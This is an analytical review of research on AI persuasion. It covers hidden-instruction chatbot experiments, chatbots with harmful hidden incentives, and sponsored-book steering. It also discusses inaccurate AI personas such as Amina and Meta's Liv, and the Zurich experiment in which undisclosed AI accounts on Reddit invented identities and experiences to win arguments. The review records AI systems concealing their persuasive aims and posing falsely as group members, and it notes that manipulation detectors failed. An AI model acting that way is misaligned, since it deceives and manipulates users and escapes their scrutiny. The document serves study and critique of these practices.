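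Timing probably explains some of this gap. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect right after it ended, whereas someone in the hidden group might last have read about UBI weeks before the final survey. Among people who'd had a conversation suited to UBI within a day of that survey, the hidden effect was 0.099. The researchers didn't assign people to this subgroup at random, but the result suggests that some of the effect had worn off for everyone else.

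### Why the subject seldom came up

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden group to come across UBI. After five weeks, only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the daily digest and put prompts suggesting economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the hidden group had seen at least one mention of UBI. They estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

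People mostly wanted to talk about things other than universal basic income (UBI). Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. When UBI came up, the assistant didn't always argue its assigned side. When it was meant to oppose UBI, it often began by conceding the benefits. Only 44% of the hidden group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

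Low exposure only partly explains why the secret instruction had a smaller effect than overt persuasion. The instruction raised the share of people who received an argument by 51 percentage points, so the researchers divided its effect, 0.034, by 0.51 to estimate the effect on people who did receive one. The result, 0.068, is less than a fifth of the overt effect. The researchers also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would have to make an argument. The third of participants with the most predicted openings received more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

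The arguments themselves were probably too slight to persuade people. Sentences that named universal basic income totaled 54 words in a typical hidden conversation, compared with 212 in a typical overt one.

### Whether participants noticed

The hidden group showed slight signs of noticing the persuasion. They rated the assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did on whether it was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 higher on whether it felt biased. The overt chatbot was rated 1.55 and 1.28 higher than the control group's assistant on the same questions. People in the hidden group were also slightly less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it to a friend, but they trusted it no less and used it about as much.

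These averages don't show how many people worked out what the assistant was doing. Participants may also have been more alert than ordinary users because they had agreed to join a study that might expose them to persuasion.

A company could have its chatbot raise a subject more often or argue harder, but Velez and colleagues expect that more users would then notice, as users did with Grok.

### What AI can do once the conversation starts

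*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the contest with debaters and canvassers. In the three experiments on opinions, people in Britain discussed a policy by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The table shows how far each kind of human moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

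| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

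The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

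That experiment changed the length, speed and content of the replies together, so it can't show that the claims alone made the difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the models' instructions in conversations with nearly 77,000 people. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use deep canvassing did worse than those with the basic instruction. However, these conversations were about policy, and prejudice may respond differently.

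If chatbots persuade mainly by giving people information, that helps explain why the hidden arguments about UBI failed. An assistant that can argue its case in only a sentence or two can't present much evidence.

Information seems to matter less for getting people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points on average. Of the eight strategies tested, giving people facts about the issue was the least effective, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

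### How long open persuasion lasts

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Five to ten months after the conversations in the contest with experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect on UBI would have lasted. If it had faded at the rate found in 2025, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.14 after a month, which is four times the hidden effect at the end of the eight weeks.

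Changes in opinion about policy may also last longer than warmth toward a group. Most of the warmth Democrats felt after talking to the simulated Republican was gone within a week. But the studies differ in so many ways that this comparison is only suggestive.

### Hidden aims when the subject has already come up

Before the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot on the same platform in which the assistant did not have to wait for a chance to raise the topic, because they paid participants to discuss social media with it. The assistant had a secret instruction to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the others a balanced account. The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden arguments about UBI. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after about nine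 weeks.

The pilot shows that persuasion can work reasonably well when people don't know about it, provided they are already talking about the subject. It doesn't show how much concealment weakens persuasion, because the overt conversation had a different subject and comparison group.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 participants choose an everyday advice question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discuss it with GPT-4o. Some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive to do something that could harm the user, such as encourage risky investments or dependence on AI. Others had a well-meaning hidden incentive or none. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but learned about any incentive only afterwards.

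On average, participants' belief in a related statement changed by 15.7 points out of 100. This average exaggerates the chatbots' influence because it counts changes in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden incentive. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone moved toward the harmful belief, which is a more useful result. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only right after the conversation, so it's unclear whether the change lasted.

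They also tested automated methods for spotting manipulative or deceptive language. Nearly all failed to predict how much people's beliefs had changed, so a conversation that looks harmless may still have changed someone's mind. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors instead give a chatbot the same prompts over time and look for changes in its answers. This could expose a new bias without anyone having to judge whether a particular sentence is manipulative.

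People may be even easier to persuade when they are shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to keep. When a chatbot was instructed to steer them toward sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% when the sponsored titles were only displayed. A chatbot also told to conceal its aim was less effective than the first chatbot but still clearly more effective than display alone, and fewer than 10% of participants detected the steering. Few people care as much about which book they pick as about their opinion of immigrants, so these figures provide little evidence about prejudice.

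The main studies hid different things:

| Conversation | Did people know it was an AI? | Did they know it aimed to persuade? | Did they know who set the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden arguments about UBI or social media (Velez and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Overt conversation about UBI (Velez and colleagues) | Yes | Most could tell | They could guess it was the researchers |
| Contest with human experts (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | They were not told | They could tell from the arguments | They could guess |
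| Conversations about 707 issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | They knew it was possible | They could tell from the arguments | They could guess |
| Advice with a hidden incentive (Shen and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |

The petition experiments are hard to place in the table. The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, but people probably notice the attempt when a chatbot keeps talking about a petition.

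None of these studies matches the conditions of a covert persona in a debate forum, which hides that it is an AI and who runs it, but not that it is trying to persuade. The participants had also all agreed to take part in research, so even those who didn't know the aim had some reason to trust the people who set it.

### From an assistant to a persona in a forum

The UBI experiment supports the view that the danger of AI persuasion is overstated. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success in experiments has not shown up outside them. This absence is weaker evidence, because persuasion that nobody notices is hard to count.

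The argument about attention probably applies even more to prejudice than to UBI when the chatbot is a general-purpose assistant. Immigration came up in only 0.3% of conversations on the platform built by Velez and colleagues, a sixth as often as economic problems. An assistant secretly instructed to change how people feel about immigrants would therefore rarely be in a relevant conversation. But even a very small effect could matter if a company produced it in hundreds of millions of users.

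Someone who posts an opinion in a debate forum and invites others to challenge it has already raised the subject and is interested in replies, so a persona can respond immediately with several paragraphs of evidence. The 0.034 from the UBI experiment is therefore a poor guide to the persona's potential effect. The 0.17 from the social media pilot and the 0.36 from the overt conversation are better guides, but they may be too high for prejudice, because people's feelings about a group are probably more settled than their views on UBI.

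A forum also differs from a private chat in that many readers will see one comment and never reply. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. A stranger in a forum also lacks the trust an assistant can build over weeks, but that may not matter much, because participants who trusted the UBI assistant were not reliably easier to persuade than those who didn't.

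The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments tested how much more persuasive an AI becomes when it falsely claims to belong to the group it is arguing about.

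## Do AI personas portray groups accurately, and who may speak for a group?

AI personas often portray groups inaccurately. They exaggerate some differences between groups, miss others, and make members of the same group sound too alike. Better source material can reduce these errors, but even an accurate persona may have no right to speak for anyone.

A portrayal can fail in three ways:

- Caricature exaggerates what sets a group apart, as when a Republican persona brings up guns in a chat about gardening.
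- Flattening hides the variety within a group, as when a hundred refugee personas all want the same thing.
- An outsider's view describes a group as other people see it, as when a blind persona keeps mentioning what it can't see.

### Early tests of caricature

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) developed an early way to measure caricature. They had GPT-4 write forum comments as 15 kinds of people, on topics ranging from broad (health) to specific (overcoming a fear of driving). For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote comments on each topic as an unspecified "person", and comments as each persona without a set topic. A persona's comments counted as caricature if they differed from the unspecified person's and sounded more like the persona introducing itself than like someone discussing the topic.

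Non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, the non-binary persona wrote about identity and activism. Broad, uncontroversial topics produced more caricature than specific ones, probably because a specific question gives the model something else to write about.

This method compares GPT-4 only with itself, so it can't show how real people would have answered. It can also miss stereotypes. For example, the woman persona had a low caricature score even though it praised its new vacuum cleaner when given no topic.

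### Comparing personas with the people they imitate

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared personas with people in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. In the summer of 2023, they told four models, including GPT-4, to answer questions from the perspective of 16 American identities based on race, gender, age or disability. They also asked 3,200 people the same questions. Some answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

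The researchers then checked whether each persona's answers were closer to those of real members or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures of similarity because no single measure covers everything that makes two written answers alike. The table shows how often a persona's answers were clearly closer to the imitations, for the three identities with the most consistent results.

| Persona | "What is it like to be …?" (24 comparisons) | Political topics (48 comparisons) |
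|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

One GPT-4 answer, written as a person with impaired vision, shows an outsider's view of that group. Its response on immigration opened with a statement of regret about not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border, which is an unlikely starting point for someone with impaired vision who has opinions about immigration.

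Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. Web pages rarely state which groups their author belongs to. White people, for instance, seldom mention their own race. When a page does mention a group, the writer may well be an outsider, since sighted people, for example, write a good deal about blindness.

The result depends on the group and the question. When judging whether a message was offensive, the personas did not lean towards the outsiders. Also, 27 out of 48 is only just over half, and the comparisons overlap because all six measures use the same answers.

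The evidence for flattening was more consistent. For nearly every model, identity and measure, the personas' answers varied less than real people's. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers to each question into five categories, such as how hard life seemed, and a hundred GPT-4 answers typically covered only three. Non-binary personas kept describing the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real participants gave more complicated accounts, including one from someone who uses both "he" and "they".

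Two simple remedies helped a little. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought its answers closer to those of real group members. Making the model's word choices more random added variety, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as those of real people.

### Whether newer models do better

Wang and colleagues expected these problems to persist in newer models trained the same way. Research from 2026 mostly supports that expectation, but the findings conflict on whether models exaggerate or reduce the differences between groups.

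Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a study that compared more than 1,500 personas with 141 real people of similar backgrounds. When a chatbot spoke as a 50-year-old African American woman, it brought up gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these, but the people in the study talked more about work, parenting, volunteering and their health. Some of the stereotyping was complimentary, which the researchers call benevolent bias, and a builder who checked a sympathetic persona only for insults would miss it.

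*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave two Claude models and two Llama models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers. Political views alone explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' predictions. Someone who learned about American politics from these personas would think the left and right were sharply divided over banks.

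The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. Their answers also reflected little about individuals. A table listing the most common answer among people with the same traits predicted Americans' answers about as well as the best models. On questions about values in 63 countries, it beat every model by 11 to 22 percentage points.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite problem, that models understate the differences between groups. Across eleven models, the typical difference between simulated groups was about a fifth of the real one. On one question, real Black and white respondents differed by 17 percentage points, but seven of the models put them within 5 points of each other. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) likewise found that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity barely changed a model's answers, and that simulated answers for racial groups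 were the least trustworthy.

Part of the disagreement may come from the traits involved, since models may exaggerate politics more than race. But a single habit could also produce both errors. Suppose a model always gives a group's most common answer to a yes-or-no question:

| Real share answering yes | Model's share answering yes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 45% in one group, 55% in the other | 0% and 100% | A small difference becomes total |
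| 60% in one group, 77% in the other | 100% and 100% | A real difference disappears |

In both rows, the model also removes all disagreement within each group. This can't fully explain the exaggeration, because Chen and colleagues still found it when they asked the models for probabilities instead of single answers.

The caricature people meet may also depend on the model. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, playing American partisans, followed a stereotype of hostility to the other party, while Gemini followed one of favouritism towards one's own. Such caricatures are not necessarily useless. The simulated Republican built by Lira Luttges and colleagues was too extreme, but still closer to real Republicans than Democrats' idea of them was.

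These studies mostly use survey questions, whereas someone talking to a persona meets one supposed member of the group. In that one conversation they can notice a caricature, but not flattening, the loss of differences between members. If a thousand Democrats talked to the same Republican persona, they would all hear much the same person, rather than the thousand different people they would hear if each talked to a real Republican.

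*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which models predicted people's survey answers much better from long interviews or detailed survey data than from age, gender, race and political ideology alone. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that a demographic profile pulled predictions towards the group average and away from the individual, and that real conversation history partly corrected this in all seven models tested. Both findings support GroupEnvoy's use of transcripts from actual students.

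*Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that even a detailed persona is too fixed, because real people show different sides of themselves in different situations. It also cites a review of 63 persona studies, only 35% of which reported anything about how representative their personas were.

### Amina and Abdalla

In 2025, a research centre at the United Nations University built two personas based on the war in Sudan. Ask Amina speaks as a refugee in the Metche camp in Chad. Ask Abdalla speaks as a commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), an armed group active in the area many of the refugees fled. When a reporter for 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* talked to Amina, the persona described escaping the town of Al Junaynah in June 2023 and trying to keep its children safe.

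Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, and People of Color in Tech (2025), which quotes his paper, describe how the personas work:

1. An AI system that Albrecht calls an "anthropologist agent" collects and organises material about the group.
2. The builders upload this material to a database.
3. When someone asks a question, software finds relevant passages and passes them to GPT-4o mini, which writes the answer.
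4. HeyGen, a service for making video avatars, gives the answer a face and a voice.

In an account of a demonstration, SCTY (2025) disputes the word "agent" for Amina and Abdalla. It describes them as talking avatars with no goals, plans or memory, and denies that Amina's material was gathered autonomously. Whether or not it was, the method doesn't require a refugee to choose or check that material.

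Albrecht's blog post *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025) gives reasons why such a persona might be useful. Surveys are slow, expensive and, in some places, too dangerous to carry out. Interpreters can distort what refugees say, and refugees may give misleading answers to aid workers who control access to food or shelter. Abdalla could let negotiators practise before meeting a real commander.

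Albrecht goes further in Columbia SIPA's *AI Agents in Global Governance*, suggesting that AI representatives of conflicting groups could discuss policy. Officials could then test policies on them before approaching the communities themselves.

### What 80% accuracy means

Albrecht compared Amina's answers with real survey data and reports that 80% were correct. The questions covered nutrition, aid and the conflict, and he says they were not in Amina's training data. He gives no comparable score for Abdalla and says only that its negotiating tactics were consistent with how leaders of armed groups are known to behave.

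Amina's score suggests that a model with the right documents can answer many factual questions about life in a camp, which could help a new aid worker prepare. But the score is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions there were and how well a simpler method would have done. With 20 questions, for example, 16 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 56% to 94%. If the questions were yes-or-no, guessing would get about half right.

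It's also unclear what a correct answer from one refugee would be, because people who answer a survey rarely all agree. If "correct" means the most common answer, a persona that always agreed with the majority would score 100%, even though few real refugees would answer that way and the portrayal would leave out the differences among them.

The topics probably also made the test easier. Questions about food and aid are largely about people's circumstances, and in *Necessary for What?*, models reproduced more of the differences in circumstances than in attitudes. A good score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that Amina describes fear, hope or grief as a refugee in Metche would. No survey could confirm Amina's escape story, because the escape never happened.

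For a needs assessment, the missing 20% could matter more than the rest. Aid agencies question refugees partly to discover what the agencies don't know. If a well failed last week and nobody has written about it, Amina will have no information about the failure but may still answer confidently about the water supply.

When Albrecht presented the personas at a workshop, humanitarian workers and conflict mediators objected to their accuracy and raised other concerns. Some feared that personas would play down real suffering, or reinforce bias by replacing contact with actual refugees. Participants also pointed out that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Albrecht agrees that personas should supplement contact with refugees, not replace it. He proposes giving affected communities the right to approve, change or reject how a persona portrays them.

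Some builders avoid having the AI speak as a refugee. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026), the chatbot is instructed not to play a refugee. Instead, it guides the user through an imagined escape and asks what they feel at each stage. The user may still come away with a false idea of what being a refugee is like. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about researchers who blindfold sighted people to simulate blindness.

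### Why accuracy doesn't give permission

A persona could match every survey of a group without having the group's permission to speak for it, just as a pollster may know exactly how a town will vote and still have no right to cast its votes. Permission doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a refugee committee could approve a persona that gets the camp's food supply wrong.

Long before language models, the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff asked in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) whether it is ever legitimate to speak for other people, especially those less privileged than the speaker. Speakers see the world from their own position, and audiences tend to find privileged speakers more credible. Even a well-meaning person who speaks for a group can therefore keep the group from being heard.

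Wang and colleagues give an example from the history of disability. Caretakers and relatives of autistic people often campaigned for medical treatment, while autistic people preferred accommodation and less stigma. The relatives knew about autism but had different priorities, and other people listened to them.

Alcoff wants people who speak for others to examine their motives and position, take responsibility for what they say, and consider its effects. She prefers this to having people speak only for themselves. Refusing to speak can be a way of avoiding the subject. Her essay, published in German as *Das Problem, für andere zu sprechen*, describes a white man who agreed to lecture on a political debate to which feminist and postcolonial thinkers had contributed. He announced that he did not feel qualified to speak for them and talked about architecture instead, disappointing an audience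 that included many women and members of minorities.

A human spokesperson who gets something wrong has to face the group afterwards, but a persona can't take responsibility for anything, so its builder has to. *Habermolt* (2026) makes the related point that AI stand-ins in public debate leave the people they represent with no direct way to influence what happens next.

Even if Amina's builders say it is only a teaching tool and doesn't claim to represent anyone, they don't fully control how people see it. In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin argues that someone can become a group's informal representative simply because an audience treats them as one. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom others treat as speaking for all Black people. If officials start asking Amina what refugees want,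 it has become a representative in practice.

A lack of complaints doesn't amount to permission either. Townsend and Lupin note that a person can gain authority by acting as spokesperson without objection, but in such cases the group comes to accept them. Refugees in Metche who have never heard of Amina can't accept it as their spokesperson by staying silent.

### Novelists, actors and armed groups

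Novelists and actors also portray people unlike themselves, and few people think they need a group's permission. Requiring it would end a great deal of good fiction and nearly all satire. This is a strong argument for allowing labelled personas in games, plays and classroom exercises without the group's permission.

The comparison with novels is weaker when a persona replaces consultation. Aid agencies don't decide how much food to send to a camp by reading a novel about refugees. Group members can also read a published novel and criticise it, but they can't see most of what a persona says in private conversations. The need for permission therefore depends heavily on how the persona is used. A persona that helps an aid worker rehearse an interview needs less permission than one whose answers go into a report on what refugees want.

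A second objection is that no single body can consent for a group. Refugees in one camp disagree with each other, and their leaders may have interests of their own. A committee of older men might well approve a version of Amina that never complains about older men. It's even harder to see who could consent for all Republicans or all survivors of assault.

No single person can sign for the whole group, but other forms of permission are possible. Individuals can consent to the use of their own stories, in which case the builder can claim to represent only those people. A varied panel of members can check the portrayal, and other members can have a way to object. The panel couldn't approve every sentence in advance, because the persona produces new ones in each conversation. But it could approve the source material, the instructions and the permitted uses, and keep the right to withdraw the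 persona. These measures would give some members real power over the persona, but wouldn't entitle it to speak for the group.

The right to reject a portrayal can't extend to every group. In the case of Abdalla, it would let the RSF veto a training tool that made its commanders look brutal or dishonest, even if the portrayal was accurate. Negotiators may need such a tool. The case for requiring a group's consent is strongest when its members have little power over how others portray them and may suffer from the decisions that follow. Refugees in Chad clearly fit this description, unlike an armed group. Political parties fall somewhere in between because they can be misrepresented but have many ways to respond.

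### Meta's "Liv"

Commercial personas can raise the same problem. In 2023, Meta launched AI characters with their own social media profiles. One of them, Liv, was a "proud Black queer momma of two" on Instagram. According to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025), Meta removed Liv and 27 other personas in January 2025 after users accused the company of "digital blackface". Meta said it removed them because a bug had stopped people from blocking the accounts.

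Much of the anger followed a conversation between Liv and Karen Attiah, a columnist at *The Washington Post*. Liv told her that its creators were mostly white and included no Black people. According to Fortune (2025), Liv described the team as ten white men, one white woman and one other person. Star Observer's *Meta Wipes Scrutinised AI Accounts, Including A "Black Queer Momma"* reports that Liv also said it changed its backstory to suit the user's apparent ethnicity.

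These statements are poor evidence about Meta. A language model can invent details about its makers as easily as it invents a childhood, and Attiah had already assumed in her questions that the team had not drawn on Black queer people. Morrow (2025), in *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*, notes that the accounts tended to lie. Accepting Liv's confession as fact is the same mistake as taking Amina's escape for a refugee's testimony.

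The objection to Liv applies no matter who built it. Meta expected AI characters to increase engagement, so it stood to profit from a made-up character's Black queer identity. Even if Black queer mothers had found Liv lifelike, they could still have objected to a company using their identity for profit without asking them.

### The race people see in a faceless AI

Liv also told Attiah that its creators regarded white as a "neutral" identity. That may not be true, but there is better evidence that many users see AI as white.

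In *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) asked 459 American adults which racial or ethnic group they associated with six technologies, including AI and chatbots. Dolan (2026) reports in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* that participants chose white for 72% of the technologies on average. The sample had equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic or Latino people, and the pattern held in every group.

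A list of races might have pushed people into choosing one, so the researchers let another 465 people answer in their own words. These participants named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were white, so white made up a little over half of all answers. The question still prompted people to think about race, so the results don't show how many would do so while using a chatbot. According to Scientific American, studies often reach different conclusions about whether people see robots as having a race.

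Seeing AI as white may affect how people treat it. Those who did tended to trust its recommendations more. Participants also gave less intellectually demanding work to systems supposedly trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to identical systems trained on data from white or unspecified people. A refugee persona might therefore seem less authoritative than a plain chatbot, even if both give the same facts.

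This also complicates experiments that compare a persona with a chatbot that has no stated identity. Some of Wu's European Canadian students may have thought of the chatbot without an ethnic background as white like them, although Wu excluded anyone who misidentified its background. A builder who drops a refugee persona to avoid speaking for refugees may end up with a chatbot that many users see as a white person talking about refugees.

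## What happened when researchers put undisclosed AI personas on Reddit?

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly argued with people on Reddit for four months through AI accounts, some of which posed as members of real social groups. The accounts changed a fair number of minds, but the experiment can't show whether the false identities helped. It ended with a formal warning, an apology and a decision not to publish the results.

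### The plan and the ethics committee's advice

The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Every direct reply has to dispute the opinion in some way. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI.

According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the experiment was one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce polarisation in political debate. A university ethics committee reviewed it in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. The committee gave non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers didn't tell the users or the moderators about the experiment.

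Little in the experiment concerned polarisation. The researchers counted deltas and did not measure how people felt about their opponents. The topics included pit bulls and living with one's parents, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), presents the work as a test of how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory.

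### How the accounts produced a comment

The experiment compared three ways of writing a reply. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received a profile of its author. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas. The process went like this:

1. A model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
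2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of the three conditions.
3. In the personalised condition, a model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The models wrote 16 possible replies.
5. Another model picked the best one in a knockout tournament.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes.

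The researchers also falsely told the models that the users had consented.

Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 remained active, posting 10 to 15 comments a day.

### The lives the accounts invented

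Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes the planned instructions, which barred the models from lying about facts and real events but let them invent a persona and past experiences. That distinction makes little sense to a reader, who takes a stranger's account of an assault as a report of a real event.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces some of the comments. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account posed as a man who said a 22-year-old woman had abused him when he was 15. The persona added that he wasn't especially traumatised and was tired of hearing that male issues deserved equal time. Another account, writing "as a Black man", attributed the spread of Black Lives Matter to algorithms and media companies that Black people didn't own. Other accounts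 claimed to be a trauma counsellor, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a surrogate mother.

In several of these comments, the supposed group member expressed a view that many people would not expect from the group. In one that Willison quotes, the AI posed as a man who said nearly all of his Hispanic wife's relatives favoured tight immigration control. Such an opinion can be more persuasive when it seems to come from inside the group. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) says those the researchers wronged include the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated, because the AI misrepresented them.

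The researchers said that a team member had reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. The review also helped hide the use of AI. Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications* quotes the advance plan, under which the team would delete any comment that explicitly mentioned that AI had written it.

The review looks like a weak safeguard against harm. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The Atlantic found another arguing that the theory of a "controlled demolition" on 9/11 had some merit. These comments seem to contradict the researchers' later statement that none of the comments advocated harmful positions.

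### From private disclosure to public apology

On 17 March 2025, the researchers wrote to the forum's volunteer moderators, explained what they had done and apologised for breaking the rule on AI. Moderator Logan MacGregor says in Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* that the researchers answered questions readily and shared their ethics documents.

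The moderators complained to the university. Their public announcement, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), lists their requests, including an apology, an internal review and no publication. The university replied that it had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. But it thought suppressing the paper would be disproportionate because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. It also said that the ethics committee had no legal power to stop publication.

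The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. By 29 April, the university had said that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

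Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then made a full apology and permanently stopped using the data. MacGregor said he had most wanted the apology and the promise not to publish. He still wanted to know whether the researchers would delete the data and whether anyone would notify the users who had talked to the accounts.

The researchers never named themselves publicly, and the moderators, who knew the principal investigator's name, kept it private. MacGregor removed a death threat from the discussion, and one of the researchers told a colleague that the team had received dozens.

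Neither Reddit nor the university seems to have announced the outcome of the legal demands or of the further inquiry the university promised in April. Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments, so other researchers can study them even though the original team has given up its data.

### Why 7.7% and 18% can both be right

The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of 7.7%. The draft paper reports higher rates for all three conditions.

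| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human direct replies | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The gap exists mainly because the draft covers far fewer comments. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts, but they discarded every post that someone later deleted, which left 478. If the three conditions were about equal in size, roughly 70 of those 478 comments earned a delta, or about 15%. The remaining 1,305 comments would then have earned the other 67 deltas, a rate of about 5%. They include comments on deleted posts, anything the accounts posted after the researchers wrote the draft, and probably follow-up replies.

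Munger objects that discarding more than half the posts could account for the whole effect. An author who dislikes the replies may delete the post instead of awarding a delta, so whether a post survives may depend on how the discussion went. This flaw is serious, but it probably can't explain the whole effect. Even if no comment on a deleted post had earned a delta, the success rate would be about 70 in 1,061 posts, or 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

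### Why "three to six times" is a weak comparison

The draft describes the AI as three to six times as persuasive as humans. The human figure covers all direct replies, including those typed in a few seconds. Each AI comment was chosen over 15 other candidates, and the median length in the released archive is 226 words. The gap could therefore reflect effort as much as skill.

The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual users. The personalised replies did better than 98% of "experts", defined as users who had earned at least 30 deltas. Munger calls such rankings meaningless because they control for neither effort nor truth. The comparison with experts is still more informative than the comparison with everyone, since people with that many deltas presumably know how to argue, though they too may write many of their comments casually.

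The AI was also allowed to make up personal experiences that helped its argument. Willison suggests that the experiment may therefore have compared debaters who could invent stories with debaters who mostly stuck to their own lives. People might well earn more deltas too if they could claim to be a surrogate mother in one discussion and a trauma counsellor in the next.

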